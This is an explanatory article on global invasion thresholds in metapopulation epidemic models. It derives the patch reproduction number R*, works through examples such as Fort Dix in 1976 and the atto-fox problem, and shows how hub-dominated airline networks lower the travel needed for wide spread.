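# Global invasion thresholds: when an outbreak spreads between linked patches and when it stays local

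## Why an outbreak can grow in one place and still not spread

In mathematical epidemiology, the global invasion threshold separates infections that stay near where they started from those that reach a large share of a set of populations linked by travel. An infection can spread easily within each population and still fall below the threshold if too few carriers travel between populations.

Suppose an isolated town has 10,000 residents, and on average one leaves for another town every two days. A new infection arrives, and each infected person stays infectious for about four days and infects 1.5 others in that time. The outbreak grows until too few people are left to infect, and about 5,800 residents catch the infection in total. Over the whole outbreak, though, only about 1.2 infectious people leave on average. An infectious traveller may recover before infecting anyone, or infect one person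 who infects nobody. On the simplest assumptions, about two in three such outbreaks end without starting another elsewhere.

Epidemiologists call such a town a patch, a local population in which everyone can mix with everyone else, and a set of patches joined by movement a metapopulation. The figure of 1.5 is the local reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of new infections that one infected individual causes in a patch where everybody is still susceptible. The textbook rule is that an infection can spread if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. *The Failure of R0* (Li, Blakeley and Smith?, 2011) collects situations in which this rule misleads, including populations split into patches.

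In early 1976, a swine influenza virus spread from person to person at Fort Dix, an army training base in New Jersey, but nobody ever isolated it outside the base. It arrived around the time recruits resumed training after the holidays. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) puts the number of infected recruits at about 230, or about 142 on a stricter count. The first known patient entered hospital on 19 January and the last on 9 February. Health officials searched hospitals and doctors' offices around the base and found plenty of influenza, all of it a different strain. The highest estimate of the swine virus's reproduction number in the systematic review *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza* is 1.2. *Transmissibility of swine flu at Fort Dix, 1976* (Lessler, Cummings and colleagues, 2007)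 describes the outbreak as a rare case of an influenza virus that spread between people but not widely.

It is less clear why the virus stopped spreading. *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* reports the view that it ran out of susceptible people. This can hardly be true of the base as a whole, since the 230 infections were about 4% of its roughly 6,000 recruits, and a virus with a reproduction number of 1.2 would infect about 31% of a freely mixing population. The recruits did not mix freely, though. They lived in platoons of 50, were confined to their company's area for the first two weeks and could not leave the post for the first four. In platoons with a known patient, between 7% and 56% of the men tested had antibodies to swine influenza. In companies without one, the median was 4%, which vaccination or infection with the other strain could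 explain. The virus seems to have spread within some platoons and then failed to spread further, as if the base were itself a set of patches. However, the other influenza strain was spreading through the same barracks in the same weeks, so Fort Dix is a useful illustration of the idea but a weaker test of it.

### Outbreaks that end and outbreaks that persist

An infection has limited time to reach another patch if people cannot catch it again. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, recovered), infected people eventually become immune or die, so the outbreak always stops, as Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2015) note in *Epidemic processes in complex networks*. In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), people can catch the infection again after recovering, and it may circulate indefinitely.

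Both models need only two rates. An infected person infects others at rate β while susceptible people are plentiful, and recovers at rate μ, so the average infectious period is 1/μ and R0 = β/μ. In the SIR model, R0 also fixes the attack rate, α, the share of the patch that has been infected by the end of a large outbreak. Someone escapes only by avoiding every infectious contact, and when a share α of the patch becomes infected each person can expect R0 × α such contacts. This gives

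α = 1 − e^(−R0 × α)

which has the solution 31% at R0 = 1.2, 58% at 1.5 and 94% at 3.

The attack rate limits how many carriers a patch can ever export, and the infectious period limits how long each of them has to travel. SIS infections escape this limit. Colizza and Vespignani (2008), in *Epidemic modeling in metapopulation systems with heterogeneous coupling pattern*, note that when R0 is above 1, an SIS infection settles at a steady level in its patch and eventually spreads to others, however rare travel is. Chance does end even a steady infection in a finite population, but this can take an extremely long time. Fowler (2021), in *Atto-Foxes and Other Minutiae*, shows for a closely related population model that the time to extinction grows exponentially with population size. The global invasion threshold therefore matters mostly for SIR-type infections.

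### What happens to the first few arrivals

Suppose one infectious person arrives in a patch where everyone is susceptible. The next event is either a new infection or that person's recovery. Infection comes first with probability R0/(1 + R0) and recovery with probability 1/(1 + R0), so at R0 = 1.5 the odds are 60 to 40. After an infection there are two infectious people, each with a chain of cases that develops independently of the other as long as the infected are few. Mathematicians call this a branching process. Write q for the probability that a chain beginning with one person eventually dies out. The chain ends at once if recovery comes first; otherwise both of the resulting chains must end. So

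q = 1/(1 + R0) + [R0/(1 + R0)] × q²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = 1/R0. When R0 is above 1, the smaller one applies, so the chain of infections from one case dies out with probability 1/R0. An outbreak that starts with n cases dies out only if all n chains do, which happens with probability (1/R0)^n. The establishment probability, the chance that n infected arrivals start a lasting outbreak in a new patch, is therefore 1 − (1/R0)^n.

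At R0 = 1.5, a single infected arrival fails to start an outbreak two times in three, and five arrivals all fail about 13% of the time. The reproduction number at Fort Dix was estimated at 1.2. At that value, a single infected soldier on leave would have failed to start an outbreak 83% of the time, and a group of five 40% of the time. The real odds of failure were probably higher, because people outside a crowded barracks have fewer close contacts.

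The formula 1/R0 assumes that recovery is equally likely on every day of the illness. Infectious periods then vary widely, and many chains fail because the first case happened to recover early. If everyone were infectious for exactly the same time, the establishment probability for one new case would equal the attack rate, as Ball, Mollison and Scalia-Tomba (1997) note in *Epidemics with Two Levels of Mixing*. At R0 = 1.5, that probability would be 58% instead of 33%. A constant recovery rate is convenient for travel models because a carrier who arrives halfway through the illness has, on average, as much infectious time left as someone infected that morning. With a fixed infectious period, the traveller would have used up part of it at home.

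### Counting infected patches

The same reasoning applies to whole patches in place of people. The patch reproduction number, R*, is the average number of new patches in which one infected patch starts an outbreak while nearly all other patches are still uninfected. The global invasion threshold is the condition R* = 1.

In the example, an infected town sends out about 1.2 infectious travellers, and each has a one-in-three chance of starting an outbreak, so R* is about 0.4. Each newly infected town also starts about 0.4 outbreaks, so the total averages about 1.6 infected towns, including the first. If ten times as many people travel, scattered over many destinations, R* rises to about 4 while R0 stays at 1.5, and the infection can spread widely through the metapopulation without becoming more contagious. It may still die out by chance in the first town or two, just as a chain of human cases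 can.

To spread between patches, an infection must therefore have both R0 and R* above 1. Colizza and Vespignani derive a formula for R* from the movement rate, patch size, attack rate and infectious period. Simulations by Cross and colleagues showed that how long a patch stays infected also matters in its own right.

### Why continuous equations miss the threshold

Many epidemiological models use differential equations that treat the number of infected people as continuous. This works well within a large town, but for spread between towns it introduces an error that removes the global invasion threshold.

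Suppose that ten people in the example town are infectious, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of leaving on a given day. The equations then move 0.0005 of an infected person to the other towns that day. In reality, one infectious person leaves on about one day in 2,000, and nobody infectious leaves on the other days. The average is the same, but in the equations the 0.0005 of a person starts infecting others at once. It grows at about 12.5% a day, reaching a full case after about two months and later an epidemic. Any movement rate above zero therefore eventually infects every town, and less travel only delays this. A real carrier may recover before infecting anyone, which ends the chain, but the equations leave out this possibility. Colizza and Vespignani call these fictitious carriers "nanoindividuals". Their calculation avoids them by counting infected patches and including the chance that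 each arrival fails to start an outbreak.

Ecologists met the same problem in models of rabies among foxes. The models reproduced the recurring waves of rabies, but between waves the density of rabid foxes fell as low as 10^−18 per square kilometre, or about half a billionth of a fox over the whole Earth. The mathematician Denis Mollison called this the atto-fox problem, after the prefix for a billionth of a billionth. In reality the virus would have died out at that density, but in the models the next wave grew from this fraction of a fox.

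Fowler, who reviews the problem, still sees a use for continuous models. He derives the standard equation from the underlying random process for large populations, and suggests that where a real infection does return, the model should include a reservoir in which it survives. For travel between patches, this means continuous equations work well once many carriers arrive, and are least reliable near the threshold, where the outcome depends on one or two people.

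### From ecology and households to patches

The practice of treating whole populations as units comes largely from ecology. Around 1970, Richard Levins studied when a species can survive across a region of scattered patches, where local populations die out and migrants found new ones. An infected patch corresponds to an occupied patch in his model, and the end of its outbreak corresponds to a local extinction. The match is imperfect for SIR infections because a town full of immune people can't be reinfected as easily as an empty patch can be recolonised.

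The reproduction number for groups, R*, came from work on households. Robert Bartoszyński had published an abstract version of the threshold condition in 1972. According to the survey *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009), Ball, Mollison and Scalia-Tomba were the first to analyse the household model rigorously for large populations. Their paper grew out of Klaus Dietz's 1993 question of whether a model of a whole population could justify the applied work that others were doing on households. In their model, an infected person has a fairly high probability of infecting each member of the same household and a very low probability of infecting anyone else in the population. R* is the average number of people infected in a household outbreak multiplied by the average number of people each of them infects outside the household. Large households count for more in the first average because an infection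 from outside is more likely to reach them.

Households of two give the simplest case, which *Statistical inference for stochastic epidemic models with three levels of mixing* (2009) works through. Let an infected person pass the infection to the other member of the household half the time, and to 0.8 people outside on average. Then

infected members per household outbreak = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5

R* = 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2

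Outside contacts alone would not sustain the infection, since 0.8 is below 1. With transmission at home it can spread.

The effect becomes extreme when the groups are large. Ball and colleagues consider groups of 1,000, such as schools, in which each infected person infects about three others inside the group and one outside. Nearly every introduction infects most of a group, and the average local outbreak has about 900 cases. R* is therefore about 900, although R0 for an individual is only about 4. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because R* counts groups and R0 counts people. If health officials vaccinate 80% of the population by covering some groups completely and skipping others, R* falls only to 180. If they instead vaccinate 80% of every group, each infected person infects on average 0.6 others inside the group, local chains die out after 2.5 cases on average, and R* drops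 to 0.5. However, this uniform programme fails if coverage reaches only 50% in 1% of the groups.

For large groups, R* in this model is the number of people infected in a large local outbreak, times the number of outside infections each of them causes, times the establishment probability, which is the chance that an outside infection sets off a large outbreak in its new group. The same calculation applies to towns, but infected people in the household model reach outsiders directly, without anyone changing groups, while infection moves between towns only if a carrier travels during the few days they are infectious.

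## Deriving the invasion threshold for identical patches

The derivation assumes a region of V identical towns. Each has N residents and direct links to k other towns, and each resident leaves with the same probability p per day. *Invasion threshold in heterogeneous metapopulation networks* (Colizza and Vespignani, 2007) derives the threshold for towns with different numbers of links. Their longer paper starts with identical towns, where the algebra is easier to follow and every factor in the result has a plain meaning.

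### How many carriers reach a neighbour

A large outbreak infects αN residents, and each of them is infectious for 1/μ days on average, which makes αN/μ infectious person-days in all. On each of those days the infectious person leaves with probability p and picks one of the k links at random, so a given neighbour receives them with probability p/k. The expected number of infectious arrivals in that neighbour, called seeds, is

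λ = (p/k) × (αN/μ) = pNα/(μk)

The example town sends out about 1.2 infectious people during its outbreak, so if it has ten neighbours, each receives an average of about 0.12 seeds.

The formula assumes that infected people are as likely to travel as healthy ones. Colizza and Vespignani acknowledge that severe symptoms or a hospital stay would keep some infected people from traveling. If only half of them could travel, λ would halve, and the region would need twice the traffic to reach the threshold.

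It also requires that few people leave while they are infectious. If 23 people a day leave a town of 10,000 and the infectious period is three days, an infected resident has a 0.7% chance of travelling in that time, so nearly all transmission happens at home. If 23 people a day left a village of 100, the average resident would move on after about four days, and we could no longer treat an outbreak as running its course in the village and exporting a few cases. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues show that a threshold must exist between two extremes. With p = 0 no outbreak leaves its patch, and with p close to 1 people move so often that the whole system behaves like one mixed population, in which any infection with R0 above 1 can spread.

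### From one generation of patches to the next

Colizza and Vespignani take the establishment probability for n arrivals, 1 − (1/R0)^n, and replace n with the average number of seeds, λ. A given neighbouring patch then has an outbreak with probability 1 − R0^(−λ).

They then count infected patches by generation. The first infected patch is generation 0, the patches it infects are generation 1, and so on. If D(n) is the number of infected patches in generation n, then

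D(n) = D(n−1) × (k − 1) × [1 − R0^(−λ)] × [1 − D(n−1)/V]

Each patch of the previous generation has k − 1 neighbours to infect, since one of its k links leads back to the patch that infected it. The next square bracket is the establishment probability, and the last is the probability that the neighbour has not already had an outbreak. Strictly, the last bracket should exclude patches infected in any earlier generation, not only the latest. In *Metapopulation epidemic models with heterogeneous mixing and travel behaviour* (2014), Apolloni, Poletto and colleagues multiply over all earlier generations in a model with two types of resident. The correction does not change the threshold, because early in the spread nearly every patch is still uninfected and the bracket is close to 1 either way.

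Without that bracket, each generation is a fixed multiple of the one before, and the multiple is the patch reproduction number:

R* = (k − 1) × [1 − R0^(−λ)]

For the example town with ten neighbours, the establishment probability is 4.6% per neighbour. Nine neighbours therefore give an R* of about 0.4, consistent with the earlier rough count.

Setting R* = 1 and solving for the traffic gives the full threshold condition:

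pN = μk × ln[(k − 1)/(k − 2)] / (α × ln R0)

Here pN is the number of residents, healthy or infected, who leave a patch per day. Only the attack rate α has no closed formula, but a computer can find it in a few steps.

### The formula near R0 = 1

Colizza and Vespignani prefer an approximate version that shows how the threshold depends on each quantity. If R0 is only slightly above 1, the establishment probability is roughly λ(R0 − 1). Substituting for λ gives

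R* = (R0 − 1) × (pNα/μ) × (k − 1)/k

The factor pNα/μ is the number of infectious people who leave a patch during its outbreak. R0 − 1 approximates the chance that one of them starts an outbreak on arrival, and (k − 1)/k is the share who do not travel back to the patch that the infection came from.

In an SIR infection the attack rate near R0 = 1 is itself about 2(R0 − 1)/R0². Putting this in and setting R* = 1 gives the critical traffic:

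pN = [k/(k − 1)] × μR0² / [2(R0 − 1)²]

Patch size affects the threshold only through the number of departures. A town of 10,000 and a city of 10 million need the same number of travellers a day to reach the threshold. The city has a thousand times as many infected residents, but each is a thousand times less likely to leave.

R0 matters much more, because a less contagious infection produces fewer carriers and makes each one less likely to start an outbreak elsewhere. Each effect contributes a factor of roughly R0 − 1, so the critical traffic rises without limit as R0 falls towards 1, roughly as the inverse square of R0 − 1. The number of links hardly matters as long as every patch has the same number, because extra links only divide the same travellers among more destinations. The factor k/(k − 1) is 1.5 for three links and 1.11 for ten.

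### How much traffic is enough

The table gives the number of residents who must leave each patch per day for R* to reach 1 when each patch has ten neighbours and the infectious period is three days, a common estimate for influenza.

| R0 | Attack rate | Full condition | Approximate formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| 1.2 | 31% | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.71 | 0.74 |
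| 3 | 94% | 0.38 | 0.42 |

At R0 = 1.1, about 12 infectious people have to leave during an outbreak, because each has about a one in eleven chance of starting another outbreak. At R0 = 2, fewer than two need to leave. A city that sends out thousands of people a day is far above the threshold for any infection with an R0 of 1.1 or more, which is one reason travel bans have to be nearly complete to stop the spread.

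Colizza and Vespignani similarly estimate about 20 travellers a day for R0 = 1.1 and the same infectious period. They describe this as the traffic between two patches, but for a patch with ten links their formula gives 20 for all the links combined (22 with the factor k/(k − 1)), or a little over two per link.

### Why the approximation works outside its range

Colizza and Vespignani warn that the approximate formula fails as R0 grows, but at R0 = 2 its two main errors largely cancel. The threshold depends on the product of the attack rate and the establishment chance, which is the chance that a single carrier starts an outbreak. The approximate attack rate is 50%, while the true one is 80%. The approximate establishment chance is R0 − 1 = 1, while the full condition gives about 0.69 per seed when seeds are few. The product is therefore 0.50 under the approximation and 0.55 under the full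 condition. A series expansion shows the same cancellation for R0 near 1. The approximation underestimates the attack rate by a fraction of about two-thirds of R0 − 1 and overestimates the establishment chance by about half of R0 − 1, so the product is too low by only about a sixth of R0 − 1.

The agreement is therefore partly luck, and it disappears if only one of the errors is corrected. At R0 = 2, using the true attack rate of 80% in the formula for R* but keeping the factor R0 − 1 gives a critical traffic of 0.46 a day, a third below the value from the full condition. A user should either keep both approximations or drop both.

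Treating the establishment probability as proportional to λ introduces a further error, because the approximation is accurate only when that probability is small. At the threshold the probability equals 1/(k − 1), whatever R0 is, so it is small only if patches have many neighbours. With ten links the error is about 6%, which is why the approximate figure for R0 = 1.1 is slightly too low. With three links it is 28%. With two links, when the patches form a chain, the approximate formula gives a finite critical traffic, but under the full condition no amount of traffic is enough, because an outbreak that can infect at most one new patch at a time will eventually fail to do so. The full condition is the one to use for sparse networks.

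### Average seeds and real travellers

Replacing n with λ is a weak point in the derivation. At R0 = 2 the threshold is at λ = 0.17, so the formula treats every neighbour as receiving 0.17 of a carrier. But about 84% of neighbours receive no carriers, and most of the rest receive one. The replacement therefore retains, to a small extent, the nanoindividuals that counting patches was meant to remove.

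Barthélemy, Godrèche and Luck (2010), in *Fluctuation effects in metapopulation models*, do the calculation with whole travellers. While an outbreak runs its course, carriers set out for a given neighbour at random moments, at a rate proportional to the number of people infectious at the time. The number of arrivals then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare independent events, with mean λ. Each arrival starts an outbreak with probability 1 − 1/R0, so the successful arrivals are also Poisson-distributed, with mean λ(1 − 1/R0). The chance of at least one is

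establishment probability = 1 − exp[−λ(1 − 1/R0)]

Colizza and Vespignani's version can be written in the same form, with ln R0 in place of 1 − 1/R0. Since ln R0 is always larger, their version overstates the chance of an outbreak. It uses the average number of carriers, which ignores that a second carrier arriving in the same town adds less to that chance than the first. For λ = 0.17 and R0 = 2, their version gives 11.1% and the Poisson version gives 8.1%.

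Correcting this raises the critical traffic by a factor of ln R0/(1 − 1/R0). In the worked example it goes from 23.4 to 24.5 a day at R0 = 1.1, from 6.9 to 7.5 at R0 = 1.2, and from 0.71 to 0.99 at R0 = 2. At R0 = 3 the increase is 65%. The correction is negligible for a barely contagious infection, the case Colizza and Vespignani had in mind, but it matters for one as contagious as a typical pandemic.

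Even the Poisson version slightly overestimates the infection's chance of establishing itself in a neighbouring patch, because it fixes the size of the outbreak that sends out the carriers. Real outbreaks in small patches vary a great deal in size. Barthélemy and colleagues simulated an SIR infection with R0 = 3 in a single patch. The average course followed the standard equations closely with as few as 100 people, but individual runs still differed noticeably in a patch of 1,000. A large outbreak doesn't fully make up for a small one, because some of its extra carriers reach neighbours that would have had an outbreak anyway. The variation therefore lowers the average establishment probability.

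*Balancing Mobility Behaviors to avoid Global epidemics from Local Outbreaks* (2024) still uses the averaged version, 1 − (1/R0)^s, to estimate a threshold for travellers who return home, where s is the number of residents infected by visitors. It then compares the result with simulations. The averaged version is adequate for locating a threshold roughly, but a reader who wants the critical traffic at R0 = 2 or above should use the Poisson form.

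### An R* above 1 makes wide spread possible

Colizza and Vespignani describe wide spread above the threshold as guaranteed in one passage, but as having only a "finite probability" in another. The second description is correct, because a chain of infected patches can die out by chance, just as a chain of human cases can.

The same kind of equation as before gives the odds. Suppose that each patch has ten neighbours and R* is 1.2, so that an infected patch infects each of its nine remaining neighbours with probability 13.3%. Let q be the probability that the chain of outbreaks beginning with one newly infected patch eventually ends. Each neighbour must either escape infection or start a chain that ends, so

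q = (0.867 + 0.133 × q)^9

which gives q = 0.65. The very first patch has ten neighbours to infect, and its chain ends 62% of the time. At R* = 2 this falls to 12%. Both figures assume that the first patch has already had a large outbreak. If the infection arrives with a single case and R0 is 1.2, this happens only one time in six, so with R* also at 1.2 the overall chance of wide spread from that one case is about 6%.

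*R*\* is therefore most reliable as a guide to what happens after many introductions. *The dynamics of disease in a metapopulation* treats it as the condition for a disease to persist in the long run when many populations are infected at the start, not as a predictor of whether a disease will spread from a small start. In its simulations a disease occasionally lasted for at least 100 time units with *R*\* below 1, though the runs may simply have been too short to see it end. *Measuring the potential of individual airports for pandemic spread*, a simulation study of the world airline network, notes that even a pure branching process varies substantially around its theoretical chance of a large outbreak. A single infection that dies out, as at Fort Dix, does not show that *R*\* was below 1.

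### Patches that share neighbours

The recursion treats the network as a tree, in which every newly infected patch has a fresh set of neighbours. In a real region, two towns that catch the infection from the same source often border the same third town, and both may send carriers there. If the first carriers start an outbreak, the second set does not add another infected town.

Barthélemy and colleagues handle this by treating each link as open with probability Π, the establishment probability, and closed otherwise. The infection can spread without limit if the open links form an unlimited cluster, which physicists call percolation. This happens when Π exceeds a critical value that depends only on the shape of the network. For a tree in which every patch has k links, the critical value is 1/(k − 1), which is equivalent to R* = 1. For a square grid, where each patch has four neighbours and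 there are many short loops, it is 1/2, compared with 1/3 from the tree formula. On a grid, R* calculated with the tree formula must therefore exceed 1.5 before an infection can spread widely.

With R0 = 3, an infectious period of ten time units and 100 people per patch, the percolation argument puts the threshold on the grid at a movement rate of 0.0011 per link. In their simulations on a grid of 50 by 50 patches, outbreaks began to spread widely at a movement rate within about 10% of this value. The tree formula gives 0.00065, about 40% too low.

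They ran the same test on a tree with three links per patch, where the agreement was worse. The percolation argument again predicts a threshold of 0.0011, but wide spread appeared only at about 0.0021. They argue that their prediction is a lower limit because it allows an infection unlimited time to cross each link, while a real wave of infection moves at a finite speed. Another likely cause is that they measured spread as the share of all patches infected. Their tree was 15 steps deep, and most of its patches lay at the outer edge. At the predicted threshold, an outbreak crosses each link half the time, so it reaches a given outermost patch in about one of every 33,000 runs. Even at 0.0021, the same formula gives an average of only about 1.5% of patches infected. Because this share stays close to zero well above the true threshold, the result is weaker evidence against the theory than the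 factor of two suggests.

On a chain of patches the outbreak always stopped, as the full condition implies. It advanced steadily in both directions until it failed to spread past a random patch at one end, and then at the other. It travelled further on average when patches were larger or movement was more frequent, but the formula for this distance was only roughly accurate.

With only a few patches the threshold loses its meaning. If three towns are all linked to one another, a newly infected town has at most one neighbour left to infect, so R* can never exceed 1. The outbreak will still reach all three if there is enough travel between them. For a handful of patches it is better to calculate the probability of each possible outcome directly.

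### The simulated phase diagram

Colizza and Vespignani checked the theory with Monte Carlo simulations that tracked each person individually and drew every infection, recovery and journey at random. In each time step, a susceptible person in a patch with I infectious people became infected with probability 1 − (1 − β/N)^I, and each infectious person recovered with probability μ. Everyone then had a chance to move to a neighbouring patch. For the comparison between thresholds, they started each run with ten infected people in one patch. At R0 = 3, this made a large first outbreak practically certain, since ten independent chains of infection would all die out in only about one in 59,000 runs.

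They first compared two movement rates at R0 = 3 in a network of 10,000 patches with about 1,000 people each. With half of all people moving in each step, the number of infected patches grew exponentially. With one person in 100,000 moving, it stayed small and returned to zero. The total number of infected people rose at first in both cases because the first patch had its outbreak regardless, so early case counts alone could not distinguish them. The comparison shows that there are two regimes, but the rates differ by a factor of 50,000, so it gives little information about where the boundary lies.

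The full phase diagram shows the share of the whole population infected by the end for each combination of R0 and p. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues give its settings as 100,000 patches averaging 1,000 people, with a recovery probability of 0.2 per step. When R0 was below 1, the infection died out at every movement rate. When R0 was above 1, the share infected stayed near zero until movement passed a critical rate, then rose. This critical rate was higher the closer R0 was to 1, as the formula predicts. For identical patches with ten links each and the same settings, the full condition gives a critical rate of 1.4% of people moving per step for R0 = 1.1, 0.41% for R0 = 1.2 and 0.04% for R0 = 2.

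The simulated boundary should not match these figures exactly, because Colizza and Vespignani produced the diagram by simulating a network where a few patches have very many links. They also simulated a network with the same size and average number of links, but where most patches have a similar number. This network is the closest of their simulations to the identical case, although its patches still differ somewhat. It also had a threshold, at a higher movement rate than the first network.

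## Unequal connections and the role of hubs

In Colizza and Vespignani's simulations, the infection could spread widely with less movement when a few patches had very many links. Most real transport networks have such hubs. Hubs affect the threshold through one factor in the formula for R*.

### How unequal real networks are

Airlines find it cheaper to send passengers through a few large airports than to fly between every pair of cities. Linking 50 cities directly takes 1,225 routes, while linking them through a single hub takes 49. Most airports therefore have only a few connections, while a small number have hundreds. *Vulnerability of weighted networks* uses airline schedules for 2002 and finds that the share of airports with k connections falls roughly as 1/k², a slow decline known as a power law with exponent 2. If airports were linked at random, one with ten times the average number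 of connections would practically never occur.

Traffic is even more unequal. *The architecture of complex weighted networks* finds that passenger totals per airport range over more than four orders of magnitude, and Colizza and Vespignani report a range of six orders of magnitude for single routes. Well-connected airports also have busier routes. In North America, according to *The effects of spatial constraints on the evolution of weighted complex networks*, traffic grows as about the 1.7th power of the number of connections, so an airport with ten times as many connections handles about 50 times as many passengers. *Modelling the Air Transport with Complex Networks* (2013) also finds a strong correlation between connections and traffic across the networks it compares. Commuting produces a similar pattern because many smaller places send workers to large towns, where jobs concentrate.

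### Why hubs catch an infection early and pass it on

More routes lead to a hub, so carriers are more likely to arrive there. A carrier who follows a random link is ten times as likely to reach a particular patch with ten links as a particular patch with one. The probability of arriving in some patch with k links is therefore kP(k)/⟨k⟩, where P(k) is the share of patches with k links and ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per patch.

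The newly infected patch can pass the infection along its k − 1 other links. Averaged over all the patches a carrier might reach, the number of onward links is

Σ (k − 1) × kP(k)/⟨k⟩ = (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩

where ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared number of links. Squaring gives hubs a great deal of weight, and a single patch with 300 links adds as much to ⟨k²⟩ as 900 patches with ten.

The traffic on each link depends on how people move. In the simplest model, everyone leaves with the same probability p per day and picks a link at random. People then accumulate in well-connected patches until a patch with k links holds k/⟨k⟩ times the average population N. Such a patch sends out more travellers but divides them among more links, so every link carries the same traffic, pN/⟨k⟩ people a day in each direction. Each neighbour of an infected patch therefore receives the same number of seeds:

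λ = pNα/(μ⟨k⟩)

When R0 is close to 1, those seeds start an outbreak with probability of about λ(R0 − 1). Multiplying by the number of onward links gives

R* = (R0 − 1) × (pNα/μ) × (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩²

One ⟨k⟩ in the denominator comes from averaging over links and the other from dividing the travellers among them. If every patch has k links, the last factor is (k − 1)/k, as in the earlier derivation. If links are placed purely at random, the number per patch follows a Poisson distribution and the factor is exactly 1, whatever the average number of links.

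### The same traffic with and without hubs

With R0 = 1.2 and an infectious period of three days, the critical traffic without the network factor is μR0²/[2(R0 − 1)²], or 6.0 departures a day from an average patch. If every patch has ten links, the factor is 0.9, which raises the critical traffic to 6.7 a day. If the average is still ten links but ⟨k²⟩ is 1,000, the factor is (1,000 − 10)/100 = 9.9, which lowers the critical traffic to about 0.6 a day.

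A region where 99% of towns have 7 links and the other 1% are hubs with 308 links comes very close to these averages. In such a region, 31% of all links lead to the hubs.

| | Every town has 10 links | 99% have 7 links, 1% have 308 |
|---|---|---|
| Average onward links from a newly infected town | 9 | 99 |
| Network factor | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| Departures a day for R* = 1 (approximate formula) | 6.7 | 0.6 |
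| Departures a day for R* = 1 (whole travellers) | 7.5 | 0.65 |
| Share of towns infected in a wide outbreak at R* = 1.2 | 38% | 1.2% |

The last row shows that crossing the threshold can have very little effect in a region with hubs. At R* = 1.2, an infected town there infects each neighbour with a probability of only 1.2%, and R* is above 1 only because hubs have so many neighbours. A wide outbreak reaches about a third of the hubs but fewer than 1% of the ordinary towns. Since infection is equally likely in both directions along a link, an outbreak that starts in a hub has about a one-in-three chance of spreading widely, and one that starts in an ordinary town has a chance of less than 1%.

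Hubs still make a large difference when travel increases. At 6.7 departures a day, the region of equal towns only just reaches its threshold, while a wide outbreak in the region with hubs would infect about a third of its towns.

### When busy routes join busy places

The model so far assumes the same traffic on every link, but airline routes differ greatly in traffic. Colizza and Vespignani let the average traffic between patches with k and k′ links be w0(kk′)^θ travellers a day, where w0 is the traffic between two patches with one link each and θ measures how much busier the routes between well-connected places are. For airlines, θ is about 0.5, so a route between two airports with 100 connections each carries about ten times as much traffic as a route between two airports with ten each.

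Suppose that everyone still leaves with the same probability p, but picks busier routes more often. The populations then settle at sizes proportional to k^(1+θ), and

R* = (R0 − 1) × (pNα/μ) × (⟨k^(2+2θ)⟩ − ⟨k^(1+2θ)⟩)/⟨k^(1+θ)⟩²

With θ = 0, this is the earlier formula. With θ = 0.5, the factor for the region with hubs rises from 9.9 to about 56, and the critical traffic falls to about 0.1 departures a day. For the region of equal towns, the critical traffic stays at 0.9 departures a day whatever θ is, because all its routes are equally busy.

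This formula suits cases where movement determines how many individuals each patch holds. Air travel does not determine the size of cities, so the formula is only a first approximation for them. However, in the data that Colizza and Vespignani cite, population grows as the number of connections raised to a power between 0.5 and 1.5.

Where city populations and route traffic are both known, it is better to fix the number of travellers on each route. A resident's chance of leaving is then the city's total traffic divided by its population. The population cancels out of the result, as it did for identical patches. This gives

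R* = (R0 − 1) × (w0α/μ) × (⟨k^(2+2θ)⟩ − ⟨k^(1+2θ)⟩)/⟨k⟩

The formula requires only that traffic in the two directions balances and that no city has more daily travellers than residents. It gives the same R* as the version with a fixed p when both use the same traffic on each route. The assumption about city sizes therefore affects the threshold only if a modeller starts from p and infers the traffic.

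Colizza and Vespignani apply the route-traffic formula to the world's airports, using ⟨k⟩ ≈ 10 and ⟨k³⟩ − ⟨k²⟩ ≈ 70,000. For R0 = 1.1 and a three-day infectious period, the critical w0 is about 0.003 travellers a day. Even the quietest real routes average about 0.01 a day, more than three times that value.

The published figure of 20 travellers a day for equal patches can't be compared directly with 0.003, because it covers all of a patch's links, while 0.003 is the traffic on one route between the two least connected airports. If every airport had ten connections, the same formula would give a critical w0 of about 0.22. The airline network's unequal connections therefore lower the threshold by a factor of about 80, not the several thousand you would get by comparing the two published figures.

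### What the simulations tested

Colizza and Vespignani built networks of 10,000 and 100,000 patches in which the share of patches with k links falls as k^(−2.1). They capped each patch's links at the square root of the number of patches, about 100 in the smaller networks and 316 in the larger. Without this cap, the largest hubs would link to one another less often than the formula assumes. They compared these networks with a Poisson network that had 100,000 patches and the same average number of links, and every link carried the same traffic (θ = 0). The infection needed more movement to spread widely in the Poisson network.

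The expected gap between the two thresholds depends on how many links the least connected patches have. If they have two each, the network factor is about 6.8 for 100,000 patches, compared with 1 for the Poisson network, so the threshold should be about seven times lower. The simulations support the direction of the effect, but they used only one exponent and equal traffic on every link, so they do not test the much larger effect calculated for airports.

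### Does the threshold vanish in very large networks?

Colizza and Vespignani conclude that in a power-law network the threshold falls to zero as the number of patches grows without limit. This holds for exponents between 2 and 3, because larger networks contain larger hubs and ⟨k²⟩ keeps growing, though slowly. With their exponent and limit on hub size, and at least two links per patch, the factor is 3.4 for 10,000 patches, 6.8 for 100,000 and about 15 for a million. Lowering the threshold to a hundredth of its value at 10,000 patches would take several billion patches, while the world has only a few thousand commercial airports.

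Real hubs can also have only so many connections. *Vulnerability of weighted networks* finds that the power law breaks off at high numbers of connections, and attributes this to a limit on how many a single airport can handle. If no patch has more than K links, the factor cannot exceed (K − 1)/⟨k⟩, however many patches there are. With an average of ten links and a maximum of 300, it cannot exceed 30, and the critical traffic at R0 = 1.2 cannot fall below about 0.2 departures a day.

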